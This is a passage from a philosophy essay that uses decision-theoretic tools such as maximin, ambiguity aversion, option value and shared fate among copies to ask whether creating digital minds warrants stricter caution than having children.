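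A risk function can't explain this, because it only adjusts a probability that the person already has. When there is only one prize, every strictly increasing risk function favours the bet with the better chance of winning it. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) therefore treats a person's attitude to this kind of uncertainty, which it calls ambiguity, as independent of her attitude to risk, so she can be bold when she knows the odds and still be cautious when she doesn't.

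Ellsberg's choices share a weakness with Allais's. Suppose the person holds bet 4 and learns that the ball isn't yellow. Red now has at least a one-third chance, while black may have no chance at all, so she would pay a fee to switch to bet 3. If she learns instead that it is yellow, she has no reason to switch. As with Allais, she can avoid the needless fee by making a plan at the start and keeping to it.

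### Rawls's conditions for maximin

Rawls thought maximin suitable only under three conditions, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) used them to build a precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets them out roughly as follows:

1. The people deciding cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
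3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner also requires that the threats be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance, which most people already consider a sensible precaution. He thinks the principle also fits climate change, and that people who disagree about climate precautions are really disagreeing about whether the principle's conditions hold.

Digital minds fit the first condition quite well. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave probabilities that digital minds will exist, but we can't infer from those figures how such lives would go. Parents usually have far better evidence about how their child's life will go. The third condition doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a life of torment is unacceptable for either a child or a digital mind. Gardiner's requirement of realism, if anything, fits children better, since we know some human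 lives are terrible.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second condition. An example shows why Rawls needed it. If one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That is sensible only if the extra gain hardly matters, or if falling from 6 to 5 crosses an important threshold.

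In the running example, refusing guarantees 0 and gives up a likely life worth +20. That gain might matter little for either of two reasons, but both apply equally to creating a child. First, some outcomes may be so bad that no gain could outweigh them, which is how the economist Jonathan Aldred (2013) interprets the condition. Anyone who believes this about a digital mind's torment must believe it about a child's too. Second, perhaps nobody loses anything when a good life never begins, since there is nobody to miss it, but that would also hold for a child who is never conceived.

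A more promising reason for a stricter rule is that machines without experiences might meet society's needs as well as digital minds could, while parents have no such substitute for a child. If so, people would gain little by creating digital minds to meet those needs. But this gives no reason to refuse a dying woman an emulation of herself.

When the gains really are small, however, maximin is seldom needed. Suppose the good life counts for only +1, while the terrible life is still worth −100. Expected value then favours refusing whenever the chance of the terrible life is above about 1%, and so at every figure from 5% to 30%. This fits Harsanyi's point that maximin gives sensible advice mainly where expected utility would do about as well. If the good life counts for the full +20, Rawls's condition fails and maximin loses its justification. Maximin would make a difference only when the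 gain is small and the chance of the terrible life is below about 1%, and then someone might well ask whether the threat is realistic.

### One rule, two verdicts

Maximin also discards too much information. A person who is unsure whether the chance of a terrible life is 5% or 30% still knows that it isn't 90%. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility that uses such partial knowledge. The person takes the set of probabilities her evidence allows, calculates each option's expected utility under every one of them, and treats the lowest result as that option's value. She then chooses the option with the highest value.

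In the running example, creating a being with chance q of a terrible life has an expected value of 20 − 120q. Suppose the chance is 10% for the child and anywhere from 5% to 30% for the digital mind. Creating the child has an expected value of +8, so the person creates the child. The expected value of creating the digital mind ranges from +14 to −16, so she values it at −16 and refuses. She uses the same rule in both cases, valuing each option at its lowest expected value. When she knows the risks, she maximises expected value in the ordinary way, and she needn't think that torment is worse for a digital mind.

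She can also evaluate a laboratory's plan to flip a fair coin to decide which being to create, unlike the person who changes her risk function when the being is digital. The overall chance of a terrible life is then between 7.5% and 20%, so the lowest expected value is −4, halfway between +8 for the child and −16 for the digital being. A one-in-a-million chance that the being will be digital lowers the value of creating the child by only 0.000024. If the digital life became one unit better in every outcome, she would value it one unit more.

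The rule also differs from maximin over outcomes, which would value both lives at −100. If safeguards reduced the top of the range from 30% to 15%, the lowest expected value of creating the digital mind would be +2. She would then go ahead, but someone using maximin would still refuse.

She could be less pessimistic and mix the best and worst estimates. Buchak describes a family of such rules, called α-maximin, which give the best expected utility a weight of α and the worst a weight of 1 − α. In her terms, a person is averse to ambiguity if the worst estimate gets more than half the weight and neutral if the two get equal weight. With a range from 5% to 30%, the person creates the digital mind once the worst estimate has a weight below about 0.47. Different ranges give very different thresholds:

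| Chance of the terrible life | Highest expected value | Lowest expected value | Refuses if the worst estimate has a weight above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | +8 | +8 | Never refuses |
| 5% to 15% | +14 | +2 | Never refuses |
| 1% to 19% | +18.8 | −2.8 | 0.87 |
| 5% to 30% | +14 | −16 | 0.47 |
| 0% to 100% | +20 | −100 | 0.17 |

The threshold of 0.47 is below one half, so a person who is neutral about ambiguity would also refuse. She would use the middle of the range, 17.5%, which gives creating the digital mind a value of −1, because expected value favours refusing above 16.7%. The digital mind therefore looks worse than the child on average in this version of the example. A range of 1% to 19%, centred on the child's 10%, isolates the effect of deep uncertainty. With that range, the person refuses only if she gives the worst estimate more than 87% of the weight, which makes her very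 averse to ambiguity.

Her attitude to known risks also matters. Buchak suggests combining the two attitudes by calculating the risk-weighted value under each probability and mixing the best and worst results. The squared risk function already rules out having the child. With the milder function r(p) = p^1.5, a person would still have the child, but would refuse to create the digital mind if she went by the lowest estimate. Someone who holds the selective position must therefore be averse to ambiguity but not too averse to risk.

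In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak herself argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for both Rawls's principle of justice and the precautionary principle, because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold those principles. If she is right, the selective position is hard to defend, since risk avoidance applies just as much to a child with the same known prospects. An example supports her view. If research established that the digital mind's chance of torment was exactly 15%, a person who had refused to create it only because she was unsure of the figure would now approve, although torment would be just as bad as before and still quite likely.

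### How uncertain is AI consciousness?

So far the uncertainty has been about how a digital mind's life would go. With real systems, builders may not even know whether there is anyone whose life could go well or badly. McClelland (2026) argues in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that this uncertainty is unusually deep. Theories of consciousness differ on which features of a system indicate it, and signs that work for animals may not work for machines. People also disagree about whether computers could be conscious at all. Biological naturalists regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon, while computational functionalists think it could arise in other materials. McClelland expects little progress on these questions because conscious experience is peculiarly resistant to scientific explanation, a difficulty known as the "hard problem".

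One response is not to build any AI system whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland calls this the Avoidance Strategy and finds it both in Metzinger's proposed moratorium and in work by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. It seems to suit deep uncertainty because nobody has to estimate how likely a system is to be conscious. But builders still have to know which systems are uncertain cases, and people disagree about that. Some confidently deny that current language models are conscious, while others think the question is open, so they would disagree about whether the ban covers those models. McClelland thinks this uncertainty about how uncertain we are makes the policy untenable.

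That conclusion seems too strong. A policy with a disputed boundary can still be clear about other cases, for example by allowing a pocket calculator and forbidding a detailed emulation of a human brain. But many of the systems people want to build lie near the boundary, so the dispute does limit what the policy can do.

McClelland's own proposal is to avoid building AI with valenced states, which are mental states with a positive or negative character. He calls a being sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad, which requires both consciousness and valence. We can sometimes rule out an experience without settling whether the creature is conscious. Sharks, for example, lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they don't experience colour, whether or not they experience anything else. Similarly, an AI system can't suffer if it has no states that would feel good or bad if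 they were conscious.

He considers using the same test to decide which existing systems to protect, but thinks it works less well there. Many machines might have such states without being conscious, and protecting them all could waste a great deal. To narrow the list, we would again have to estimate how likely each machine is to be conscious.

The running example gives another reason to focus on valence. Suppose a system would have the child's prospects if it were conscious, but the chance that it is conscious could be anything from 0% to 100%. A system without experiences counts as 0, so the expected value of building it runs from 0 to +8, which is never worse than not building it. Now suppose the chance of consciousness is exactly 50%, but the chance of a terrible life if it is conscious lies between 5% and 30%. The expected value then runs from +7 to −8, and a person who uses maxmin expected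 utility refuses to build it. A lower chance of consciousness reduces the expected good and the expected harm in the same proportion, so it cannot turn a positive expected value negative, but a higher chance of a terrible life can.

Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, ties valence more closely to consciousness, describing valence as a "coloring" of experience that cannot occur without at least minimal consciousness. In her framework for deciding what we owe to AI systems, the other features matter morally only once there is stronger evidence of consciousness. McClelland anticipates this objection and replies that even if unconscious states can't have valence, we can still look for states that would have it if they were conscious. This answer works for ruling out suffering, which is all his version of avoidance requires.

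It is less clear whether the question of valence is as tractable as McClelland hopes. He cites research by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and distinguished these from felt emotions. Other researchers have tested whether language models will make trade-offs to avoid states described to them as painful, or studied which conversations they choose to leave. But a model might have learned from its training text to respond as if it had such states, or it might be playing a character. We also do not know whether valence requires a body. Mikeda, who wants evidence from a system's architecture as well as its behaviour, finds no valence in base language models and no credible architectural evidence of it in Replika, an AI companion app. McClelland admits these difficulties but thinks ordinary research can reduce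 them.

His policy has a substantive reason for treating children and AI differently. Children plainly have valenced states, but we don't doubt that they are conscious, so they don't raise the dilemma he wants to avoid. The same reason would exempt an emulation that we knew to be conscious, even if its prospects were poor. The policy would also rule out a machine whose consciousness was in doubt, whether it would be contented or miserable. Someone mainly concerned about torment would therefore need to add a rule about how the lives are likely to go.

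### Uncertainty on both sides

A pessimistic rule can make almost any action look bad if we apply it to one option and not to its alternative. So far, the example has treated not creating as worth exactly 0. But McClelland notes that limits on advanced AI could deprive countless beings of its benefits. He thinks critics should have to show that progress requires valenced states, and he leaves open whether it does. Suppose nobody knows how much we would lose by refusing, and refusing could be worth anything from −20 to 0. The lowest expected value of creating the digital mind is still −16, which is higher than −20, so maxmin expected utility now favours creating it.

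The value of a good digital life is uncertain too. If electronic minds could live much longer or happier lives than ours, the good outcome might be worth anything from +20 to +200. The expected value would then range from −16, with a 30% chance of a terrible life, to +185, with a 5% chance. A person who uses maxmin expected utility considers only the lower figure, so she would refuse to create the digital mind. If she gave the two figures equal weight, she would value creating it at +84.5. Her refusal therefore depends on pessimism, for which she needs a reason. Buchak allows that there may be a good case for requiring ambiguity aversion when a choice affects other people, but that would apply to parents as well as builders.

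Some choices that people readily accept are also deeply uncertain. McAuliffe (2023), in *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare*, discusses what the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness, in which we have reasons to think one action's indirect effects will be better than another's, and reasons to think the opposite, but can't tell how to weigh them. McAuliffe's example is whether to preserve large plant-eaters such as elephants. They eat food that would otherwise support many small animals with short and possibly miserable lives, but some of those lives may be mostly pleasant. He thinks this kind of uncertainty affects many other subjects.

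Having a child could be a choice with deeply uncertain effects. The child will affect people the parents never meet, and may have descendants for centuries. If deep uncertainty about such effects is enough to make a choice impermissible, few couples could ever have children. Someone who applies the stricter rule only to digital minds can reply that it concerns only the life of the being created, and that we have much better evidence about children's lives. This is a fair reply, but she must then also leave out the wider effects of digital minds, including any danger they pose to humans.

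Even the child's own prospects are not known exactly. If the parents' evidence allows anything from 8% to 12%, the expected value runs from +5.6 to +10.4 and they can go ahead. If it allows 20%, perhaps because they expect war or don't know how severe an inherited illness will be, the lowest value is −4 and they can't. The first people to try IVF successfully had no record of earlier IVF children. Anyone who thinks they were right to try must explain why their evidence from ordinary births was good enough, and then allow builders of digital minds to argue from similar cases.

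The width of the range is the easiest part of the argument to manipulate. Raising the top of the digital mind's range from 16% to 17% changes the lowest expected value from +0.8 to −0.4. A person who already wants to refuse can choose 17% as sincerely as she could choose a convenient risk function. If she includes every probability she can't disprove, the range runs from 0% to 100% and maxmin expected utility becomes maximin, with all the difficulties that brings for ordinary life.

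She can reduce this suspicion by deciding how to set the range before she knows what it implies. Buchak observes that when several plausible climate models give different probabilities, scientists tend to report the whole spread rather than an average. A builder could likewise use the whole spread of informed people's estimates, leaving out any that have no evidence behind them. Parents would have to set the range for their child the same way. A couple who relied on their own best guess but required the builder to consider the most pessimistic expert would be using two standards of evidence.

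The exact range often won't matter. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that rough ranges may be enough to calculate expected utility in clear cases such as Kate Bainbridge's. If a company plans to create a digital mind whose chance of torment is between 20% and 60%, the expected value of creating it is negative across that whole range, from −4 to −52.

### When ambiguity aversion works against digital minds

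Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities may be less willing to help beings whose sentience is uncertain. McAuliffe finds that such aversion to ambiguity favours helping farmed animals over wild ones, because the most numerous wild animals, such as krill and insects, have low and vague probabilities of being sentient. It also favours basic research on both groups. Aversion to the worst outcomes instead favours helping wild animals, because so many of them might be suffering.

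He builds on an analysis by the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who separated these attitudes when comparing help for humans with help for farmed animals. She later returned to uncertain sentience with Bob Fischer in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024). Digital minds raise the same problem once they exist. Suppose a donor can either help a child, which certainly does 5 units of good, or pay to end a computer system's possible suffering, which does 20 units of good if the system is sentient. The chance that it is sentient lies between 10% and 70%, so the expected benefit of helping it is between 2 and 14 units. If the donor compares the lowest expected benefit of each gift, she helps the child. The same aversion that led her to oppose creating the system now leads her to leave it without help, even though the middle of its range, 8 units, exceeds the child's 5.

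The result changes if she considers the whole situation instead of only the difference she makes. If she helps the child, the system may go on suffering, and the lowest total expected value is 5 − 14 = −9. If she helps the system, its suffering ends and the total is 0 whatever the chance of sentience. Maxmin expected utility, applied to totals, therefore favours the system. Buchak's discussion of charity explains the reversal. A gift with uncertain effects can reduce the uncertainty in the world if it insures against something bad that may already be happening.

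So a person who appeals to deep uncertainty has to say which of these she cares about. If she dislikes acting when the benefits are unclear, she has a reason not to create digital minds, but also a reason to neglect any that other people create. If she wants to limit how bad things could be overall, she has a reason both to avoid creating digital minds and to protect any that exist, but she must also count what people could lose if nobody creates them.

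This choice bears on policies that already rely on precaution. When we can't settle whether a system is sentient, Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking whether it is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. A candidate has a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and we know enough about it to design precautions. In a commentary on Birch's book, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion, because these forms support different policies, and for a justification of precaution that is more sensitive to the kind of case. Birch gives priority to avoiding the mistake of treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing. The donor who avoids unclear benefits would make that mistake whenever the system turned out to be sentient.

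## Can irreversibility or shared fate justify it?

A person who doubts how a digital mind's life would go can wait and try to find out more, since she could still create it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out why waiting can be valuable when a decision is permanent. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to logging. If they preserve the forest now, they can still allow logging later, but they can't bring back an ancient forest once it has been cut down.

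Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are neutral about risk, because they overlook the chance to make a better decision once they know more.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it as the difference between two averages. If v is the value of the created life and not creating is worth 0, then

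option value = E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what a person can expect if she decides after learning v, and the second is what she can expect if she has to decide on today's estimates. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns.

Suppose the 10% chance of a terrible life in the running example comes from a possible flaw in the digital mind's design, and that research would show whether the flaw exists. Creating the mind now has an expected value of +8. If the person waits, she creates it only if the design is sound, which gives her a 90% chance of +20 and a 10% chance of 0. Waiting is therefore worth 18 minus the value lost by delaying, and she should wait if that loss is less than 10. She can reach this conclusion without any special aversion to risk.

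The gain shrinks if the research is less informative:

| What happens during the wait | Value before the cost of delay | Wait if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Research settles whether the design is flawed | 18 | 10 |
| Research would detect the flaw half the time, with no false alarms | 13 | 5 |
| There is a 30% chance that research settles the question | 11 | 3 |
| Nobody learns anything | 8 | 0 |

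People who disagree about whether to create the mind now can often agree to wait. With the squared risk function, waiting for conclusive research is worth 16.2 before subtracting any loss from delay, while creating now is worth −2.8. If the chance of a flaw could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, a person who uses maxmin expected utility values waiting at 14 and creating now at −16. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies a maximin criterion to a person facing total uncertainty and reaches results similar to the standard ones, though with different quantities.

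The size of option value is hard to know in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more during a one-year delay greatly affected what they would pay. For digital minds, too, the case for waiting depends on what would be lost by delaying and how good the research is.

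Caviola and Saad asked experts whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of 65 thought it would be bad. Some thought little would be lost by waiting, because people could still benefit from AI systems without experiences. The sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds important, so the survey is weak evidence about expert opinion in general. But it shows that someone can favour a long delay without wanting a permanent ban.

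### Births are irreversible too

Irreversibility alone is a poor trigger for a stricter rule. Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible in the sense that the time can't be recovered, and that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. A rule triggered by changes that are both permanent and very bad would cover a child's terrible life as well as a digital mind's.

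The builders of a digital mind might even be able to undo their decision in a way that parents cannot. Suppose they could recognise that the mind was suffering and end its life early, so that the bad outcome was worth −5 in total instead of −100. Creating the mind now would then be worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−5) = 17.5. Waiting for conclusive research would still be worth 18, so the advantage of waiting would fall from 10 to 0.5.

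This depends on the builders noticing the suffering and acting quickly. If they noticed only half the time, creating the mind now would be worth 12.75. Because digital minds could run much faster than people, a response might also come too late. If a mind ran a thousand times faster than a person and its builders took a day to notice its distress, it would have had nearly three years of experience by then.

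Deleting the mind might also wrong it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that death may be bad in itself, and that dying young may be a great loss for a being that could have lived much longer. If deletion did the mind a further harm worth −45, the bad outcome would be worth −50 and creating the mind now would be worth 13. If the further harm were worse than −95, deletion would be worse than letting the terrible life continue. The builders could instead pause the mind and perhaps restart it when they knew how to help, but it may not have agreed to that either.

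The better argument from irreversibility is about an industry rather than a single mind. A laboratory may be able to delete a mind from its own computers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A commenter on *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, a post by Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, compares this problem to factory farming. Once people everywhere depend on AI systems, it will be much harder to change course if those systems turn out to have bad lives. This is a good reason for caution about releasing digital minds widely, but it applies less to a laboratory that creates one and keeps control of it.

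Refusal can be irreversible too. A dying woman who wants an emulation of herself may have no chance to create one ten years from now. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay can mean missing an important opportunity, and that reversibility is a matter of degree. Similarly, Sunstein notes that people would pay a great deal to keep the option of having another child, but waiting too long can remove it.

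Declining fertility gives many couples a reason not to wait that a laboratory doesn't have. Couples may also have less to learn by waiting, because much of the uncertainty about a child's life comes from accidents, illnesses and relationships that no research before the birth could predict. So a person could follow one rule, to wait when the likely information outweighs the harm of delay, and still have a child now while postponing a digital mind. Under the same rule, a couple expecting an important genetic test result next week would wait for it.

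A temporary ban may also be harder to lift than its supporters expect. One of Elmore's critics argues that a long ban on sentient AI would require schools, governments and the media to encourage a general fear of risk, which could outlast the ban and make people less willing to create other kinds of life. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts worried that a moratorium would become permanent. In the running example, waiting for conclusive research is better than creating digital minds now unless the chance of a permanent ban is above about 56%. If the delay itself loses 5 units, that threshold falls to about 28%. A temporary ban can therefore be the better choice even with a considerable chance of becoming permanent, but these figures assume that the research will succeed.

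### Will waiting teach us anything?

People who want to postpone digital minds often say that we understand consciousness too poorly to create them safely. If that ignorance is permanent, waiting cannot improve the decision, and we still lose something with each year of delay.

Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, gives several reasons to expect the ignorance to last. Most theories of consciousness are too vague to show which machines would be conscious. Engineers could also build a system to pass a proposed test without giving it the deeper features the test was meant to detect. Even if a machine behaved exactly like a person, perhaps no experiment could show how closely its internal organisation must resemble ours for it to be conscious. McClelland is similarly pessimistic about consciousness, though not about valence.

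Elmore writes that we may never understand what created minds experience any better than we do now, but that more time and study may also bring fundamental insights. She thinks pausing is the only safe approach either way. One can consistently support a pause while unsure whether research will succeed. In the table above, even a 30% chance of success justifies a delay that loses less than 3 units. But the two possibilities support different policies. If research succeeds, the pause can end with a better-informed decision. If it can't succeed, a pause for the sake of safety has no natural end, and its supporters need a reason to refuse permanently to create digital minds.

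Elmore believes that it is wrong to create a life of suffering but not wrong to leave a happy life uncreated, and she expects digital minds to be quite likely to suffer. These views could justify refusing to create them even if nobody ever learned more. But her moral view also applies to having children, so to exempt children she would have to rely on their being less likely to suffer.

Some useful knowledge might be easier to get than an answer about consciousness. Dung's pessimism mainly concerns which machines can suffer, and it is strongest about the near future. During a delay, people could still find out how owners treat humanlike systems, or whether laws against abusing them work. Preparation could also improve the lives of future digital minds without any new information about consciousness. If better laws reduced the chance of a terrible life from 10% to 2%, creating the mind later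 would be worth +17.6, so waiting would be worthwhile if the delay lost less than 9.6 in value. Parents can have the same reason to wait, such as when they expect to leave a war zone next year.

Perhaps we can learn about digital minds only by creating them. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible step brings new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts feared that a moratorium would prevent people from learning from a few early digital minds while the stakes were low, and that when it ended, much greater computing power might allow huge numbers to appear at once, before anyone was ready. How much we could learn from early minds depends on how closely later ones resemble them.

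### Copies that share one fate

Every human birth produces a different person, and even siblings can have very different lives, but digital minds might not vary in this way. Shulman and Bostrom note that people can copy software exactly, quickly and cheaply if they have enough hardware. A company could also delete an old mind and replace it with a copy of the newest version. Dung warns that cheap copying could lead to trillions of suffering beings, especially if people didn't recognise that the original was suffering.

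If a design has a flaw that causes torment, every copy may have it. This matters to someone who applies a convex risk function to total welfare. Suppose that 1,000 children are born, each with an independent 10% chance of a terrible life. About 100 will have terrible lives and about 900 will have good ones, so the total is fairly predictable. Now suppose that a company creates 1,000 copies of one digital mind, with a 90% chance that they all flourish and a 10% chance that they all suffer. The expected total is +8,000 in both cases, but the squared risk function values them very differently:

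| Number of lives | Risk-weighted value of each independent birth | Risk-weighted value of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| 10 | about +2.0 | −2.8 |
| 100 | about +6.0 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | about +7.4 | −2.8 |

A person who applies the same attitude to risk in both cases would therefore approve of the 1,000 births and reject the 1,000 copies, although each child and each copy has the same chance of a terrible life. She doesn't need a special rule for digital minds, because she treats the cases differently only because the copies' fates are linked.

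Each couple decides about only one child, and under the squared function, that gamble is worth −2.8 if considered alone. To get the more favourable result, they have to treat their child as an addition to a larger population. The 1,001st independent birth adds about 7.7 units to the risk-weighted total, while the 1,001st copy subtracts 2.8. But the couple must then judge a single emulation the same way, and it would also add about 7.7 if its fate were independent of everyone else's.

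Human fates aren't fully independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war, and each child has a 55% chance of a terrible life if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each child's overall chance is still 10%. But with very many births, each one's value under the squared function is now about +2.6, because a war would harm so many children at once. Genetic engineers who made the same untested change in a thousand embryos would create a similar risk. But digital minds with different designs and owners might share less of their fate than exact copies would.

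Shared fate also makes a small trial more informative. Suppose a company planned to create 1,000 copies but made one first, and could tell reliably whether it was suffering. The company would create the other 999 only if the first one flourished. This plan has an expected value of 17,990, compared with 8,000 for creating all 1,000 at once. Even with the squared function, it is worth about 16,181. So a risk-avoidant person who objected only to the shared fate of the copies should prefer the trial to a permanent ban. But the first mind would still face a 10% chance of torment, mostly for the benefit of others.

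### Whose risk counts?

Independent births have an advantage over copies only if we apply the risk function to total welfare. Mogensen thinks that respecting individuals' attitudes to risk requires evaluating each individual's gamble first. Someone who does this must reject the births as well as the copies, because one child's gamble is the same whether or not another child's fate depends on the same draw.

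She must therefore decide whether a 10% chance of 1,000 terrible lives is worse than the near certainty of about 100, even though the expected number is the same. One reason to fear the shared disaster more is that 1,000 people with terrible lives would have no fortunate copies to help them, whereas 900 people with good lives might help the other 100. But such help would change how well those lives go, so the values in the example should account for it. For someone who cares only about each individual's prospects, a shared fate is no worse.

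Maximin gives no reason to prefer the births either. Among 1,000 independent births, at least one child will almost certainly have a terrible life, while there is a 90% chance that none of the copies will. Someone who mainly wants to avoid creating even one terrible life therefore has a stronger objection to the births than to the copies. If she applies maximin strictly, she rejects both, since either could produce a life worth −100.

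It is also unclear how many individuals the copies would be. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the original. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises a related problem about copies that run separately but never diverge, because they have exactly the same program and inputs. If 1,000 such copies count morally as one mind, their total risk-weighted value is −2.8 instead of −2,800. The squared function still weighs against creating them, but the stakes are no greater than for a single life. Copies with different experiences are easier to count separately, but they may also share less of their fate.

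Finally, shared fate matters much less if the group is small compared with everything else a person cares about. Suppose she also cares about the world's 8 billion people, whose average welfare is uncertain by about one unit, following a bell curve. The total for humanity is then uncertain by about 8 billion units. With the squared function, creating 1,000 copies now adds almost 8 units per copy, which is nearly each copy's expected value. But creating a billion copies subtracts about 2 units per copy, because their shared fate has a large effect on the total.

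Numbers like that may not be far-fetched. The median estimate from Caviola and Saad's experts was that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans, assuming the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. If those minds were mostly copies with a common design, a person could reasonably be more cautious about mass-producing them than about having a child, but no more cautious about creating a laboratory's first emulation.

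## How can a principled exception be told from a motivated one?

A person can give a good reason for being more cautious about a billion copies of one mind than about a single birth. A critic may still suspect that the person was already cautious, perhaps from finding conscious machines repellent or disliking the companies that would build them, and found the reason later. The critic may suspect the same kind of bias in an engineer who hopes to build such a machine and is persuaded by expected-value arguments.

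### Choosing a principle to fit the conclusion

There is some evidence that people do this. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when someone is deciding whether to harm him for a greater good. Eighty-seven percent said his race shouldn't matter, and the same share said his nationality shouldn't.

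The researchers then gave 88 students a story in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half read that the man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. The others read that he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers chose the names to suggest that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. The students rated the act and general claims, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. Liberal students were more willing to accept the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, when Chip died than when Tyrone did. More conservative students' answers didn't differ reliably between the two versions.

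A second version, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the name of an injured man thrown from a sinking lifeboat and produced the same pattern. Of the members of the public, 92% said they would have answered the same way if the victim had been of another race.

Conservatives did the same thing in a study about the Iraq war. Early in the war, 144 students read about an attack whose planners foresaw, but did not intend, the deaths of civilians. Conservative students accepted the deaths more readily when American troops killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberal students' judgments did not differ reliably between the two cases.

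These studies were small, and several of the main results only just reached statistical significance. They also relied on the fact that nearly everyone agreed race and nationality were irrelevant, so a principle that shifted with them was probably serving some other purpose. People don't agree that being digital is irrelevant, so someone who gives different answers about a child and a digital mind may simply believe that they differ in a way that matters.

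When 38 students read both trolley stories, they gave almost identical answers to the two. Liberals who first rejected sacrificing Tyrone also rejected sacrificing Chip, and those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both sacrifices. People tended to stick to the principle they had applied to the first case. A person who formed her rule while imagining a tormented machine could therefore start again, imagine a couple who want a baby, and see whether she arrives at the same rule. If she doesn't, she has learned that the order mattered, but she still has to work out which rule is better.

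### Why some risks frighten us more

A person can also be selective without wanting any particular conclusion. Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that a strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because doing nothing has risks too. It seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He traces this to several habits. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and when an outcome frightens them, they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. They mind losses more than missed gains. They tend to think nature is benevolent, and they forget that precautions have side effects.

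Most of these habits would make creating a digital mind seem worse than having a child. Films have given us vivid pictures of imprisoned machines. A terrible digital life is easier to imagine as a loss than a good one that never begins. Birth is also natural, unlike programming. But we easily overlook suffering in things without faces, and people who profit from a system have a reason to think it feels nothing. Sunstein's account therefore gives a person reason to check whether she has counted the risks on both sides, but it doesn't show that fear of digital minds is exaggerated.

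### A suspect motive doesn't refute an argument

Suppose a man who hates his neighbour's dog argues that owners should keep dogs on leads near sheep. His hatred may explain why he raised the matter, but loose dogs are still a danger to sheep. Likewise, if an argument against creating digital minds has true premises and its conclusion follows from them, it is still a good argument even if the person making it would have said anything to stop the project.

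Her motive does weaken the evidence we would otherwise get from her finding an argument at all. Suppose ten decision rules all look respectable, and each has a 30% chance of allowing children while forbidding digital minds, for reasons unconnected with whether the rule is correct. If those chances are independent, someone who tries all ten will find at least one such rule about 97% of the time, so her success is almost no evidence for her conclusion. If she had settled on her rule years earlier, to decide how much insurance to buy, what it implies about digital minds would be stronger evidence.

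Starting from a verdict can also be reasonable. Harsanyi rejected maximin because it would stop people from crossing the street, and most of us find that convincing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that some widely held ethical principles, combined with plausible claims about insects and future AI, would take away most of the priority that humans now receive. They disagree about how far this method can go. One is tempted to accept the conclusion, while the other would rather change the principles.

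Both responses are reasonable, but the second is only as strong as our grounds for the verdict it protects. We have excellent grounds for thinking it can be rational to cross a street. Hardly anyone has grounds that good for thinking it would be a mistake to create a well-protected digital mind, so that verdict gives a rule less support.

### Four tests

Since we can't observe motives directly, it is more useful to examine the rule. An exception is more likely to be principled if its defender can meet four conditions:

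1. She can state the trigger, the feature that calls for the stricter rule, without mentioning digital minds.
2. She applies the rule wherever the trigger occurs.
3. The rule doesn't forbid the precaution that it recommends.
4. She can say what evidence would end the caution.

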